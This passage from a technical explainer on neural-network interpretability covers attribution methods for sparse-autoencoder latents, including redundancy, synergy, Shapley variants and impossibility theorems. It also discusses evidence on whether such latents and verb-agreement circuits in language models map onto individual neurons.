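Comparing the effects of silencing a neuron and switching it on distinguishes the first two latents. For the third, both effects are zero, and only experiments on pairs of neurons show how they drive the latent. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of n components requires intervening on every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512 neurons.

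Redundancy also makes any short list of neurons arbitrary. For the second latent, a learned mask can keep a, b or c with the same loss. If two neurons always have the same activity, the encoder may read the first after one training run and the second after another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such collinear inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The ranking must be wrong about at least one encoder, change between runs, or leave the two neurons tied.

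### Measuring redundancy and synergy

A direct remedy is to score pairs of neurons as well as single ones. The interaction between a and b is

F(both) − F(a only) − F(b only) + F(neither)

With two neurons, the pairwise interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the conjunction max(0, a + b − 1) and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant latent min(1, a + b). Its sign therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Shapley values do not. However, the list of pairs is much longer than the list of neurons, since 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs, and pairwise interactions still miss effects that require three neurons.

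Neuroscientists often measure redundancy and synergy from recordings instead, without intervening. A simple measure is

synergy = I(a, b; z) − I(a; z) − I(b; z)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the neurons' activity provides about the latent. Suppose that each neuron is active half the time. If the neurons are independent and the latent is active when exactly one of them is, neither neuron alone provides any information, but together they provide one bit. The synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both neurons are exact copies of the latent, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy.

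This measure can't replace interventions, because it measures how much the neurons' information about the latent overlaps, not whether the latent would still activate if one neuron were removed. If the two neurons are independent, it gives 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits both for a latent that needs both neurons and for one that either neuron can activate alone. The values match because swapping "active" and "silent" turns one case into the other.

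Redundancy and synergy can also cancel. If two neurons share one bit about a latent and jointly determine a second bit that neither provides alone, the measure is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Partial information decomposition separates the redundant, unique and synergistic parts, but the redundant part has several competing definitions. The number of terms also grows from 4 for two neurons to 18 for three and 166 for four.

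### Correlated noise and activation patterns

In the four-neuron example, neuron 1 carries s + d and neuron 2 carries only d, so the best readout of s gives them weights 1 and −1. Statisticians call an input like neuron 2 a suppressor, and many attribution methods give it credit. In a model with two inputs, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy, credits the suppressor when the inputs are positively correlated. Activation patterns give the suppressor zero credit.

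Haufe and colleagues compute these patterns from the readout weights and two covariance matrices. For a single latent, the pattern is each neuron's covariance with the latent, divided by the latent's variance. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4. The latent x₁ − x₂ equals s, whose covariance is 1 with neuron 1 and 0 with neuron 2, so the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0).

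The calculation gives the least-squares answer to how the neurons' activity depends on the latents:

x = Az + ε

The columns of A are the patterns, and the remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the latents. So the pattern for s shows what s drives only if everything the model leaves out is uncorrelated with s. If s and d have a covariance of 1 and the model has only the latent s, the pattern becomes (2, 1), which again includes neuron 2 even though s doesn't drive it. Adding d as a second latent restores the pattern for s to (1, 0).

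The latent must also be accurate. If s and d are independent but the readout weights are 1 and −0.5, the latent is s + 0.5d and its pattern is (1.5, 1). Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a latent shows up in its pattern and recommend interpreting a pattern only alongside evidence that the latent is accurate.

The method was tested on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 measurement channels and a strong distractor that overlapped with a weak signal. Readout weights from three versions of logistic regression had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the signal's true pattern, while the activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the activation patterns did. This is strong evidence for the method when the data are linear mixtures, as they were here.

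Penalising the readout's absolute weights didn't solve the problem. It gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.76 for penalising squared weights. Haufe and colleagues explain that a readout can be sparse when many channels express the latent, or dense when only one does. If 100 neurons are perfect copies of s, a readout needs only one of them. But if one neuron carries s plus 99 independent disturbances, and 99 other neurons each carry a different one of those disturbances, the readout needs all 100 neurons to recover s, even though only one carries it. Sparse connections in an encoder are therefore poor evidence that a feature drives few neurons. Haufe and colleagues suggest putting the sparsity penalty on the pattern instead, if there is reason to expect that few channels express the signal.

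Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum, and then converts those weights into a pattern using nearby data. In their example, three inputs mix two signals with a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d

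The model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, so the pure disturbance x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. But the covariance of x₃ with the weighted sum is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so x₃ gets a zero in the pattern, which is (1, 2, 0).

The calculation assumes that the inputs vary together near the chosen point in the same way as they do across the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood they would vary almost independently, so the pattern would be the gradient again. Users therefore need a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlated noise but narrow enough for a linear approximation. PatternLocal did better than the other methods on an image benchmark with known answers, after the researchers tuned each method on validation data.

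### Cancelling excitation and inhibition

Suppose that some neurons add 5 to a latent's weighted sum and others subtract 4.9, leaving the latent at 0.1. The neurons' scores add up correctly, but the two groups' shares of the latent are 5,000 percent and −4,900 percent, and a small change in either group could switch the latent off or double it. If the second group subtracts 6 instead, the latent switches off, and we can't use gradients of its output to find out why.

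Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied such cases in vision networks. They attributed the value before the ReLU and added up the positive and negative scores separately. Gradient times input was accurate enough for this in most layers, where its total correlated almost perfectly with the pre-ReLU value, but it did much worse for pixels.

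A "tense" image has large totals of both excitation and inhibition. For a unit that detects curves, some tense images contained a curve with the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. Inhibition has a clear function here, because without it the unit would respond to the wrong images. In other tense images, excitation and inhibition came from the same location and were harder to interpret.

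Superposition can produce the same scores without any such function. Suppose two neurons store three features, as h₁ = f₁ + f₃ and h₂ = f₂ + f₃. A latent for the first feature can compute max(0, h₁ − h₂), which is correct whenever only one feature is present. When that feature is f₃, the neurons contribute 1 and −1. These scores are large even though the input contains nothing related to f₁, and the inhibition only removes interference. Hamblin and colleagues raise this problem for their own method. Large cancelling scores therefore don't show that a network combines evidence for and against a feature.

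### Latents that depend on silent neurons

Some latents are active because a neuron is silent. For example, if z = max(0, 1 − a), where z is the latent and a is the neuron's activity, then z = 1 when a = 0. Multiplying weight by activity still gives the neuron a score of zero. So does every method that compares the neuron's activity with a baseline of zero, because the activity equals the baseline. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average activity of, say, 0.8, the latent rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 1, and the neuron gets credit for the full increase of 0.8.

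Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) subtract an offset from each neuron's activity before applying the encoder weights. A silent neuron with an offset of 0.8 and a weight of −1 then adds 0.8 to the weighted sum. Leaving out the offset would remove this neuron from the list of contributing neurons.

The drawback of an average baseline is that it can give different scores to neurons that play identical roles. If z = a + b, both activities are 2, and the averages are 1.9 and 1.1, then a scores 0.1 and b scores 0.9. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends this result, arguing that an input at its average can't explain why the output differs from its average. That is reasonable for explaining what is unusual about a moment, but misleading for listing all the neurons that keep the latent active, because a neuron that fires steadily would never appear on the list.

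### Competition between latents

A TopK encoder switches latents off abruptly when others are stronger. In the sparse coding model of Paiton and colleagues, the competition is gradual. Each latent inhibits the others in proportion to the overlap between their decoder weights, and the values settle where

uₖ = (drive to latent k) − Σ (overlap of k and n) × zₙ

zₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

The drive is the latent's decoder weights times the neurons' activity, and the sum runs over the other latents. Researchers call this "explaining away" because once one latent accounts for the activity, that activity is no longer evidence for competing latents.

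A neuron can keep a latent off even if the latent has no weight on that neuron, because latents inhibit each other. Suppose latent 1 has decoder weights (1, 0) on two neurons, latent 2 has (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 0.1. Their overlap is 0.6. If the neurons' activity is (0.6, 0.8), latent 2 has a drive of 1 and settles at 0.9. Latent 1 has a drive of 0.6 but receives 0.54 of inhibition from latent 2, which leaves 0.06, too little to switch it on. If we silence neuron 2, latent 2 switches off and latent 1 rises to 0.5.

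A latent's effective weights also change with the input. When only latent 1 is active, its effective weights on the neurons are (1, 0). When both latents are active, solving the two equations gives latent 1 effective weights of (1, −0.75). Its effective number of neurons rises from 1 to about 1.9, although no connection has changed. Connection sparsity in the decoder therefore doesn't limit how many neurons can influence a latent.

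Paiton and colleagues measured a related effect in networks trained on natural images. Without competition between latents, all inputs that produce the same response in a latent lie on a flat surface, so the latent has the same preferred direction everywhere. With competition, the surfaces were curved, and more so as the number of latents grew relative to the number of input dimensions. SAEs usually have many more latents than neurons, but this result doesn't apply directly to SAEs with a ReLU encoder, because their latents don't compete.

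### Many small contributions

If three neurons each add 1 to a latent's weighted sum and 1,000 others each add 0.01, the total is 13, and the top three supply only 23 percent of it. If every neuron has activity 1, these contributions are also the weights, and the effective number of neurons is only 3.2, because a long tail of small weights barely affects that measure. A list of three neurons would therefore leave out most of the sum.

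A threshold makes the error worse. If the latent is max(0, sum − 5), its value is 8. Keeping only the top three neurons gives 0, while removing them still leaves 5. The three-neuron circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 0.63, where a perfect circuit would have 1 and 0. Testing neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each of the 1,000 changes the latent by only about 0.1 percent, which noise can easily hide.

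The tail matters much less if its signs are random, because the 1,000 small contributions then typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction, not 10. We can't tell from the sizes of the scores alone whether the contributions cancel this way. It helps to report how much of the latent remains as the list of neurons grows, instead of only naming the top neurons.

### Shapley values for correlated neurons

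The Shapley values so far set absent neurons to a fixed baseline. Many users instead average over activity that the neurons really had, and they disagree about which moments to include. If S is the set of neurons that are present, the two options are:

interventional: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version draws the missing activity from all moments, while the conditional version draws it only from moments when the neurons in S had the values they have now.

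*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* gives a simple example. Two neurons, x₁ and x₂, always have the same activity, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the latent depends only on x₁. The scores below are for a moment when both are 1. The second encoder, which is not in the paper, gives the same latent as the first for all activity that actually occurs, because x₂ never exceeds x₁.

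| Encoder | Version | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = x₁ | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| z = x₁ | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z = x₁ + 10 max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Interventional | −2 | 2.5 |
| z = x₁ + 10 max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first encoder supports using the interventional version. The conditional version gives neuron 2 half the credit, even though changing neuron 2 would have no effect on the latent. The paper argues that an encoder's inputs cause its output, so we should ask what happens when we set them, which breaks their correlation with each other.

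The second encoder shows the opposite case. The state x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 dominates its interventional scores, but that state never occurs, so the encoder was never trained to give sensible output there. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that ignoring dependence leads to misleading conclusions when inputs are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that the interventional version is nevertheless the default in recent releases of widely used software.

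Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they chose the features by interventional scores. In a second experiment, they used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group.

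This resolution seems right. The interventional version is the natural choice if we want to know which neurons change a latent when altered, although it can force the network into unrealistic states. The conditional version comes closer to measuring which neurons correlate with the latent. Chen and colleagues also found that a model whose penalty spreads weight over correlated genes reduces the need for conditional scores, so some of the dispute is about how sparse the model should be.

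Neither version shows which neurons a real factor drives. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood glucose test taken after breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. Breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes, but Shapley values from observed data give carbohydrates a negative score for it, because a large breakfast is another explanation for a high reading. Neuron 2 in the four-neuron example plays the same role as breakfast, since it is informative about s only when we also know neuron 1.

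Martin and Haufe's remedy replaces the observed context with an intervention:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the target, such as diabetes, and do(S) means setting the other variables to chosen values. If we set the glucose level ourselves, it carries no information about its usual causes, and the score for carbohydrates falls to zero. But computing this score requires knowing what causes what, which researchers rarely know for hundreds of recorded neurons. Scoring each neuron on its own would also remove the false credit, but it would miss joint effects, such as a latent that is active when exactly one of two neurons is active.

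### The impossibility theorem

A neuron's high attribution score doesn't reliably show that raising the neuron's activity would raise the latent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

The idea is easiest to see with one neuron, whose activity x is 1 and whose baseline is 0. One encoder computes the latent z = x. In another, z rises from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls along z = 2 − x. Both latents equal 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline, so by the summation property the neuron's score is 1 for both. But raising the neuron's activity slightly above 1 raises the first latent and lowers the second.

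The theorem applies to methods with the summation property that are also linear, at least for sums of separate functions of each input. Integrated gradients and the usual Shapley values qualify. Two further conditions concern the setting:

- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of x that we are asking about.
- The possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a wide choice of piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

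Choose any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule that guesses between them from the scores. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where these are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can improve one without giving up at least as much of the other.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that typical networks are this bad, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

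The theorem matters less for the latents of an ordinary SAE. The output of a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU can't rise and then fall as one neuron's activity increases, so the second condition fails, and the sign of the encoder weight shows whether increasing that activity can raise or lower the latent. The theorem can still apply to deep encoders and to outputs that many layers separate from the neurons. Even then, the scores are still literally shares of the change from the baseline.

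Other researchers have responded by dropping the summation property. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that the usual requirements force the scores of smooth models to resemble gradient times input, up to an error that grows with the model's curvature. They keep linearity and build scores from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. One version averages the output over all values of the other inputs between 0 and 1. It distinguishes the conjunction of three neurons, where each neuron gets 1/6, from the redundant latent, where each gets 1. But the scores total 0.5 and 3, so they can no longer be read as shares of the latent's output.

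Arora and colleagues' scores also lack this property. Their main reply is that their method optimises the user's objective directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is a fair defence if the objective is to find a circuit. Someone who wants to know the effect of raising one neuron would have to train on that objective or simply raise the neuron and measure the result. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated trials work if the output can't change too steeply. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90 percent of real dependencies without false alarms.

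### Attributing to groups of neurons

If neurons act together, it seems natural to score them together. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures the error from scoring inputs individually. For each subset of inputs, it compares the output when only that subset is present with the sum of those inputs' scores, then adds up the errors over all subsets.

For the conjunction of three neurons, scoring each neuron 1/3 gives a total error of 3. The best possible single scores are all zero, with an error of 1. A single group that contains all three neurons, with a score of 1, has no error, because the score counts only when the whole group is present. You et al. prove that one group per term is enough to eliminate the error for any polynomial. They also calculate that, for some simple polynomials, the smallest possible error of single scores grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

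Redundancy needs more groups. The latent that any one of three neurons can activate corresponds to the polynomial

a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc

If any one of three neurons is enough to drive a latent, an exact description requires seven overlapping groups, three of which have negative scores. This is harder to read than the sentence "any one is enough".

A simpler approach is to choose separate groups in advance, for example by cell type or by correlated activity. Near-identical neurons then belong to the same group, so there is no need to choose arbitrarily between them. But the group {a, b, c} gets a score of 1 whether the latent needs all three neurons or any one of them, so the score again fails to distinguish conjunction from redundancy. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the impossibility theorem to groups.

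Attributing a latent to a group is also less specific than tracing it to individual neurons. The group of all neurons explains every latent perfectly but doesn't identify which neurons matter. The method of You et al. learns up to 20 groups for each input, each containing 20 percent of the input features. For a layer of 512 neurons, that would mean about 100 neurons per group, far too many to trace a latent to particular neurons.

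## Do sparse features in language models correspond to single neurons?

Most of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that researchers have compared with neurons don't match any single neuron. A language model can still make a verb agree with its subject when all but a few hundred of its neurons are fixed at their average activity. Both findings can be true because they come from different models and address different questions.

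### Comparing latents with their closest neurons

Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons that match four of the latents in their one-layer language model, including the Arabic-script latent. That latent is quite specific, since Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the text on which the latent is active. They first checked whether any of the 512 neurons had Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated it most. Only one neuron did, and of its 20 examples, one contained Arabic script and 18 were in English.

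They then correlated the latent's activity with each neuron's over about 40 million examples. The best match was neuron 489, the one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It was also the best match for a latent that responds to Hebrew, with a correlation of only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues think it makes sense for languages to share neurons, because different languages rarely occur together. A third latent responds to base64, a format that writes data as letters and digits. The neuron that best matched it had a correlation of 0.18 and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the most correlated neuron and the neuron with the largest decoder weight were different, and neither responded mainly to DNA.

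In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their SAE had about a million latents and was trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. All earlier layers add their output to this stream, so a latent could copy a neuron from any of them. The researchers therefore correlated a random sample of latents with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82 percent of the latents, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected some of these pairs, the latent and the neuron had almost nothing in common.

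A reader quoted in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog discussion, points out that the other 18 percent of features must correlate more strongly. This is expected, because some neurons have a single purpose. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French and another that responds to six unrelated short sequences of text.

A correlation of 0.3 between a latent and a neuron is hard to convert into a number of neurons. If a latent is the sum of n independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is 1/√n, so 0.3 would mean about 11 neurons and 0.1 would mean 100. But the correlation is also about 0.3 if the neuron responds to many features, such as ten equally rare languages, and the latent responds to just one of them.

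A latent can depend on a single neuron yet correlate only weakly with it. Suppose a neuron's activity x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the latent is z = max(0, x − 0.99). The latent is active 1 percent of the time, and its correlation with the neuron is 0.15. Looking at the neuron's top examples would reveal the match, because the latent is active on those examples. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent. Templeton and colleagues describe inspecting only the neurons with the highest correlations, so they may have missed a few such matches.

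Decoder weights give more direct evidence. In a replication that appeared alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and measured how many neurons were needed to explain each latent's decoder weights well. One neuron was enough for 4 percent of latents, and 2 to 10 neurons for another 4 percent. The remaining 92 percent had weights on many neurons. Nanda also found from the weights' kurtosis that they were spread less evenly across neurons than they would be after a random rotation, so the neurons' axes were still special.

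In the full post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda explains why this is puzzling. If a neuron responds only to French, we can think of the MLP layer's nonlinear function as a soft threshold for French. It is much less clear what the separate thresholds do for a latent spread across hundreds of neurons.

### Measuring inside the MLP layer

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* starts from a model's behaviour instead of its latents, and argues that earlier work underestimated neurons by measuring them in the wrong place. In the Llama models that it studies, an MLP layer works in two steps:

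h = SiLU(Gx) × Ux

m = Wh

Here x is the layer's input, and G, U and W are weight matrices. The first step multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry to give h, the activities of the layer's neurons. The second step mixes these activities into m, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAE latents treated the entries of m as the neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of h separately, which gives h a privileged basis, but nothing comparable happens to the entries of m.

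The 64-neuron Hadamard example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of 64 neurons writes to all 64 entries of the output m with weights of 0.125 or −0.125, and that the model's choice of verb depends on only one neuron. A circuit of neurons then has one member. Each entry of m carries 1/64 of that neuron's effect, so a circuit of entries needs 58 members to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, even though the behaviour is just as simple.

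In the 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, explaining how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects took far more neurons than latents. That study belongs to the earlier line of work, so its neuron count is probably much higher than necessary.

### How many neurons does agreement need?

The main experiment used the agreement tasks from that same study and the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B. There are four kinds of unfinished sentence:

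| Sentence | Correct verb | Changed sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |

For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to compute attribution scores for units, each of which was one neuron or one latent at one word position. They wanted to explain the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the same verb in the wrong number. They kept the units with the highest attribution scores, set the rest to their average activity, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

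With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar faithfulness and completeness, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. RelP, the form of relevance propagation that needs only one backward pass, eliminated this size difference, even though it also slightly improved the circuits for SAEs of the MLP output. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, even if we count each neuron only once.

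The attribution scores may explain why the place of measurement matters so much. Neurons' scores varied more than those of other units and included more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for most of the effect. The important neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the important output entries were concentrated in the last two.

Most real text has no obvious counterpart to form a matching pair, so the researchers repeated the attribution with only the original sentences and a baseline of zero. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output entries, whether the researchers set the excluded units to their average or to zero.

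Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two models from another family, gave similar results. In the 2B model, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, and they came close to circuits of SAE latents. Increasing the SAE from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference. This is good evidence that the result isn't specific to Llama or to one set of SAEs. The evidence is weaker for other behaviours, because all these tests used the same four kinds of sentence.

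The figure of 200 neurons also leaves out the attention heads, which move information between words. These continued to work because the ablations replaced only the type of unit under test. Nor does the figure show how the neurons affect each other. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, so a circuit with few neurons can still be far too complicated to draw.

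### From Dallas to Austin

A second case tests whether the neurons in a circuit can be interpreted. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reasoning in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers with sparse latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the study with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals.

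For the question about Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the model's five most likely next words. The researchers had automatically generated descriptions of every neuron, and picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
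|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| State | 6 | the idea of a state, in English or several languages |
| Capital | 6 | the idea of a capital; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts in which a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", among others |

The researchers then multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the group for "state", and the changes fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

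One neuron in layer 23 affected most of the 50 questions. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activity could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

Two different models and two different kinds of unit led to the same six groups, which is striking, but the researchers knew what groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions. They left out 234 other neurons that RelP also scored highly. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The group for Dallas contains no neuron that responds mainly to Dallas. The model seems to represent the city through neurons for Houston and for Texan places in general, which is closer to a distributed code than the group's name suggests.

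### Few neurons for a behaviour, many for a latent

Suppose that a latent for plural subjects is the sum of 100 neurons, z = h₁ + … + h₁₀₀, and that the model's choice of verb is determined by y = h₁ + h₂. The latent then has an effective number of 100 neurons, while the behaviour depends on two. The small circuit doesn't make the latent any easier to trace. The correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet concern latents, like z, while the agreement circuits concern behaviour, like y.

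Comparing two similar sentences can shorten the list further. Suppose that only h₁ and h₂ differ between "The parents" and "The parent". If we use one sentence as the baseline for the other, even the latent z traces to just these two neurons, because the other 98 are equally active in both. Those 98 neurons may still be what makes z respond to plural subjects in other texts. Setting excluded neurons to their average activity shortens the list in the same way, because the average keeps whatever all the sentences have in common. A circuit for agreement therefore needn't include the neurons that detect English, though the model would probably fail without them.

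An SAE has to work for all kinds of text, so its latents must stay inactive on millions of examples that have nothing to do with verbs. Much of their encoder weight may serve that purpose, like the weight on neuron 2 that cancels a disturbance in the four-neuron example. This is a plausible reason why latents use many neurons, but none of these studies measured correlations and circuits in the same model. Differences between models could also contribute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that the multiplication in newer MLP layers may let a model store more features while keeping its activity sparse, and the one-layer models of 2023 had no such multiplication.

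### What latents leave out, split and absorb

An SAE only approximates the activity it summarises. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active at a time, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the MLP layer's activity with the reconstruction from an SAE with 4,096 latents harmed the model's predictions 21 percent as much as removing the activity altogether. With 131,072 latents, the figure was 5.5 percent.

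The missing activity can matter for a circuit. In the four-neuron example, the activity (3, 1, 2, 2) became (3, 1, 2, 1) after reconstruction. If the output is y = x₃ + x₄, its value is 4, but the latents account for only 3. Researchers often add the difference between the activity and its reconstruction to the circuit as an "error term". Arora and colleagues give this term its own attribution score, and the agreement experiment also allowed error terms in circuits of latents. But an error term is a list of numbers with no interpretation, so counting it as one member makes a circuit look sparser than it is. Circuits of neurons need no error terms, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

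**Splitting** means that one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in an SAE with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. Of the three, one responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

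The three base64 latents have similar decoder weights, so they write to mostly the same neurons. Their encoder weights differ more, which helps the SAE distinguish them. The neurons a latent reads from therefore depend on how many latents the SAE has, while the neurons it writes to can stay almost the same when it splits.

**Absorption** happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general one's work. Suppose that neuron 1 is active for every country and neuron 2 only for France. An SAE could have these latents:

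| | "Country": decoder weights | "France": decoder weights | Active latents for France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct the activity exactly, but activation sparsity favours the one with absorption. If we scale the decoder weights to length 1, the latents' values for France add up to 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it. With absorption, the "country" latent does not activate for France, which you would not expect from its name.

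Absorption also makes the latents harder to trace. The "France" latent writes to two neurons instead of one. The encoder of the "country" latent has to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 to keep the latent inactive for France, so it also reads two neurons. Activation sparsity can therefore increase the number of neurons per latent, even when each feature has its own neuron.

The Arabic-script latent has a gap that looks like absorption. In several examples, it fails to respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent responds instead. Bricken and colleagues attribute such gaps to splitting. Absorption is a kind of uneven splitting, so the two are hard to tell apart from a few examples.

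Latents can still be useful despite these problems. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found that the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model's SAE, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Findings about latents may therefore carry over between models more easily than findings about neurons.

### Neurons that seem to have one purpose

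Conversely, a neuron can look simpler than it is on a narrow dataset. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe would look like a neuron for HTTP requests in a dataset of server logs, and like a neuron for citations in a collection of scientific papers. A neuron that responds equally to ten rare languages has a correlation of about 0.3 with a latent for one of them, as calculated above, but the correlation rises to 1 if the dataset contains only English and that one language. A high correlation on a narrow dataset is therefore poor evidence that a latent corresponds to a neuron.

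Even with a broad dataset, researchers can misjudge a neuron if they look only at the examples that activate it most. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to respond to one thing when they are most active but respond to several at lower activity. They therefore took examples from 11 levels of activity, and one of them scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for latents. Templeton and colleagues also found latents more interpretable than neurons when they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random examples of each.

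These comparisons used random neurons, but researchers select a circuit's neurons for their effect on a task. The agreement circuits give only limited evidence that selected neurons are more likely to represent a single concept. In a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative for plural subjects in English and positive for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

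On the English test sentences alone, both neurons would probably seem to respond only to grammatical number, because their other responses appear only in a wider range of text. A behaviour can therefore trace to a few neurons even though several of them also take part in other computations, so changing one may affect far more than the choice of verb.

People can make the same mistake with latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" for a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the latent's strongest responses are almost all to the bridge, while its weaker ones include responses to other bridges and tourist attractions. They argue that strong responses matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour.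 That is a reasonable defence of the name, but someone tracing the latent to neurons still has to decide whether to explain all of its activity or only the strongest part, and that choice may change which neurons they find.

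## Does building sparsity into a network make it traceable?

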